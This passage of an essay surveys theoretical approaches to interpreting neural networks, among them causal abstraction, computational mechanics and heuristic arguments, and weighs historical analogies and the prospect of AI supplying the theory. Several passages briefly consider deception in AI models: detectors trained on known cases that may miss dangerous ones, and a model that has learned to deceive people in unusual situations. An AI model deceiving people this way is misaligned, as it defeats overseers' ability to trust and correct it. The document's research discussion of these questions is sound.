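Causal abstraction gives a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first calculates s = a + b and then adds c. To test this:

1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, where s is 3.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 6, where s is 9.
3. Copy the activations that supposedly hold s from the second run into the first.

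If the claim is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, using the task of deciding whether a price lay between two limits. Alpaca behaved as if it worked out a yes-or-no answer for each limit.

Causal abstraction needs a rule for which activations correspond to which variable. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. They found a perfect match even for a language model that had random weights and could not do the task. The first of the four tests guards against this problem. Sharkey and colleagues also note that causal abstraction has not yet produced a standard way to divide a network into units.

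### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, defines states from the data. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, so an ideal predictor has to remember only the state.

Suppose that someone tosses a hidden coin. Coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 20 percent, and after each toss there is a 10 percent chance that the person swaps them. At first, either coin is equally likely. Then:

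1. One head raises the probability of coin A to 0.80. Allowing for a swap lowers it to 0.74.
2. A second head raises it to 0.84 after allowing for a swap. A tail would instead lower it to 0.43.

A network that predicts the tosses well should keep track of this probability, even though nobody has told it there are two coins. With three hidden possibilities, the probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal predictor visits can form a fractal. Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data of this kind in 2024. Its activations contained a linear image of the fractal, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recounts. This is impressive evidence because the theory had predicted the exact shape.

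Later experiments also support the theory. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so the full list of probabilities needs 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately needs only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that transformers learn the compact version even when they have room for the full one, and that they start with it even if the processes are not independent. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives ordinary language models long sequences from such processes. After 15,000 tokens, linear probes recovered the probabilities better than several controls did.

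The theory has two important limits. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences unlike those in its training data. Calculating the triangle and its fractal also requires knowing the hidden process, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is looking for something between a proof and a measurement, which it calls a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a calculation, and treats the parts of the calculation as independent unless there is a reason not to. For example, multiplying ½ by itself 30 times shows that the chance of 30 fair coins all landing heads is about one in a billion. We would have to toss all 30 coins about a billion times to expect to see this once.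 If two of the coins are glued together, the estimate is wrong, and a further argument has to correct it.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests how a heuristic estimator could measure the quality of an explanation. If we have no argument about a trained network's structure, we should expect its loss to be no better than that of a network with random weights. A good explanation should bring this estimate down towards the real loss. The same approach might estimate the chance of a disastrous output too rare to turn up in testing.

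*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows both mathematically and in experiments that calculating the average output of a wide untrained network is more efficient than random sampling. The method works out the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. So far this works for untrained networks. Trained networks are much harder because training makes the weights depend on each other in complicated ways.

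Of these four approaches, only heuristic arguments clearly need a formalism that doesn't exist yet. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, causal abstraction uses the existing theory of causal models, and computational mechanics predates the transformer by decades. The main difficulty with these three is applying them to large networks.

### A theory of data

Another view is that theorists have been studying the wrong thing, because a network's success also depends on its data. Suppose that a network has seen the correct yes-or-no labels for nine of ten numbers. The tenth label could be yes or no, and without some assumption about the data, neither is more likely. This is the idea behind the "no free lunch" theorem, and it means that networks can generalise only because real data have structure. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify photographs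 well can also memorise random labels, from which there is nothing to generalise. An explanation of why they succeed on real photographs must therefore cover the data as well as the network and its training.

The structure of data can also explain some network internals. Language models often arrange the months in a circle. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Then the main patterns in a table of these frequencies are a sine and a cosine with a period of twelve months, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. This explanation uses nineteenth-century mathematics. Simon and colleagues cite several recent papers that connect the geometry of features to correlations in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues also predicted scaling exponents from the statistics of text.

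But the data can't be the whole explanation either. A table that stores every training example contains the same data but doesn't generalize to new cases. The orbit experiments give a better counterexample, because networks trained on the same kind of orbits seemed to learn either forces or ellipses, depending on how many past positions they could use. Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of data and a theory of learning. That seems right, and the theory of data is probably less developed.

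### Too much detail to compress

Neural network internals may have no compact description. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2019 that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His advice was about building AI, but the argument also applies to understanding it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 1.75 gigabytes of facts. A fact such as a minor politician's birthday can't be derived from a general law, so a complete description of a model that stores it would have to include it.

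Organisms similarly retain accidents of their evolution. One of the nerves to a giraffe's throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, a detour inherited from fish. Natural selection explains why such detours exist, but nobody could have worked out the nerve's route from natural selection alone.

However, detailed contents can have a simple format. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, but the genetic code, which translates genes into proteins, is a table with 64 entries. A network might also store millions of facts in the same few ways. A theory of how it stores and retrieves them would then explain a lot about the network without listing the facts.

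Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a more serious possibility, that networks use "alien concepts" that no human could understand, however well explained. They say that interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, but offer no argument that they are. There is a little encouraging evidence from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions of the same kind. But people can learn to use a concept without being able to say what it is, and the researchers had selected these concepts partly for being teachable.

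### Oversight without a theory

Simon and colleagues distinguish two camps in mechanistic interpretability, an ambitious one that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic one that wants tools for particular problems. Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic approach in December 2025. They had become less hopeful about completely reverse-engineering networks and preferred to measure progress on tasks that matter for safety.

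The history of medicine supports the pragmatists. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. Doctors used it safely for most of those 72 years because they could see what it did to patients. The history of steam engines also supports the pragmatists. Boilers kept exploding for decades after Clausius completed the thermodynamic theory, and one explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts in 1905. Inspections and construction standards did more to prevent such accidents than the theory did.

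Some tools are already useful without a theory. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a single direction from a sparse autoencoder identified ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. But they also report that dictionaries built from general text usually had no good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chats did. No theory had predicted this difference. Every fitted formula has this weakness, but it matters more here than it did for Balmer. An engineer who wants to detect deception, for example, has to train the detector on known cases, and the most dangerous cases might look different.

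I think the pragmatists are right that oversight can be useful before we have a theory, but that leaves open whether it can be reliable enough for very powerful systems. The case for theory is strongest where a single failure would be unacceptable, because running n tests can't rule out failures much rarer than one in n.

### How good is the historical analogy?

Neural networks differ from the historical cases in at least four ways.

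**We already know the equations.** Newton and Bohr had to discover the rules that planets and electrons follow, but anyone can read a network's rules in its code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a reversal of the natural sciences, because researchers use experiments to understand a mathematical object. Knowing the rules should shorten the gap, but it helps less than one might expect. A new idea about physics closed nearly half of the historical gaps, and networks leave no such idea to find. Knowing the rules also doesn't guarantee an explanation. Physicists have had the equations for fluids since the 1840s and still have no general theory of turbulence. The simplex method has been a puzzle for 79 years, although people wrote every step of it.

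A researcher today can train a hundred small networks in an afternoon, change any activation and run the same input again, whereas Halley died before his comet returned and confirmed his prediction. This speed should considerably shorten the time between finding an accurate formula and explaining it, at least for small networks. Large ones cost far more to train, and outsiders usually can't inspect the weights of the best ones. Researchers who can measure everything may also be misled, because people who look at thousands of quantities will find some patterns by chance, as with combinations of particle masses.

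Neural networks keep changing. Hydrogen was the same in 1926 as in 1885, but a theorist who spends ten years on one network design may find that nobody uses it any more. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* treats the speed of engineering as a serious obstacle, because careful mathematics is slow. This could lengthen the wait for an explanation, though perhaps not by much. Transformers have been the standard design for language models for most of the time since 2017, and in the Imbue interview Simon says that methods have settled enough to make the science easier. Steam engines also changed a great deal between 1712 and 1824, but Carnot's limit applies to all of them, and to petrol engines, because it doesn't depend on the design. A theory of features that depended on the details of one kind of network would be less durable.

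A network's contents may not compress into a short theory, which makes a complete explanation less likely, however long we wait. Astronomy met a similar limit. In 1596 Kepler wanted to explain why there were six planets and why they were at their particular distances from the Sun. Newton's theory explained how planets move, but not their number or distances. People still count it as a triumph because they stopped expecting a law of motion to answer those questions. Researchers may likewise come to explain how a network stores and combines facts, and treat the particular facts as accidents of its training data. But some of those accidents may matter for safety, such as whether a model has learned to deceive people in some unusual situation.

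### Could AI supply the theory?

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we understand it. They reply that theory is already useful, that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. They wrote this in April 2026. By the end of November, AI systems had settled several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, which considerably weakens the claim that a sudden solution by AI alone is unlikely.

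AI could help soonest where theorists have already stated the problem precisely. It might extend proofs about linear networks to nonlinear ones, or determine whether heuristic arguments can always match sampling. A computer can check such proofs even if nobody understands them. But checking that a theorem follows from a definition of a feature doesn't show whether the definition is any good.

Still, definitions of features may be easier to test than most new concepts in mathematics. An AI system could propose thousands of definitions and score each one by how well it predicts the effect of changing a network's activations. No one in 1885 could have tested theories of the atom nearly as quickly. But the system might find a definition that scores well and means little, such as "begins with e, except elephant". Researchers could guard against this by testing the definition on networks and tasks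 that the system had not seen.

An explanation from AI might also be correct but too long for anyone to follow, like the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. If such an explanation predicted how a model would behave in new situations, engineers could still use it to catch failures. But they would have to trust the system that produced it, unless they could test the predictions themselves.
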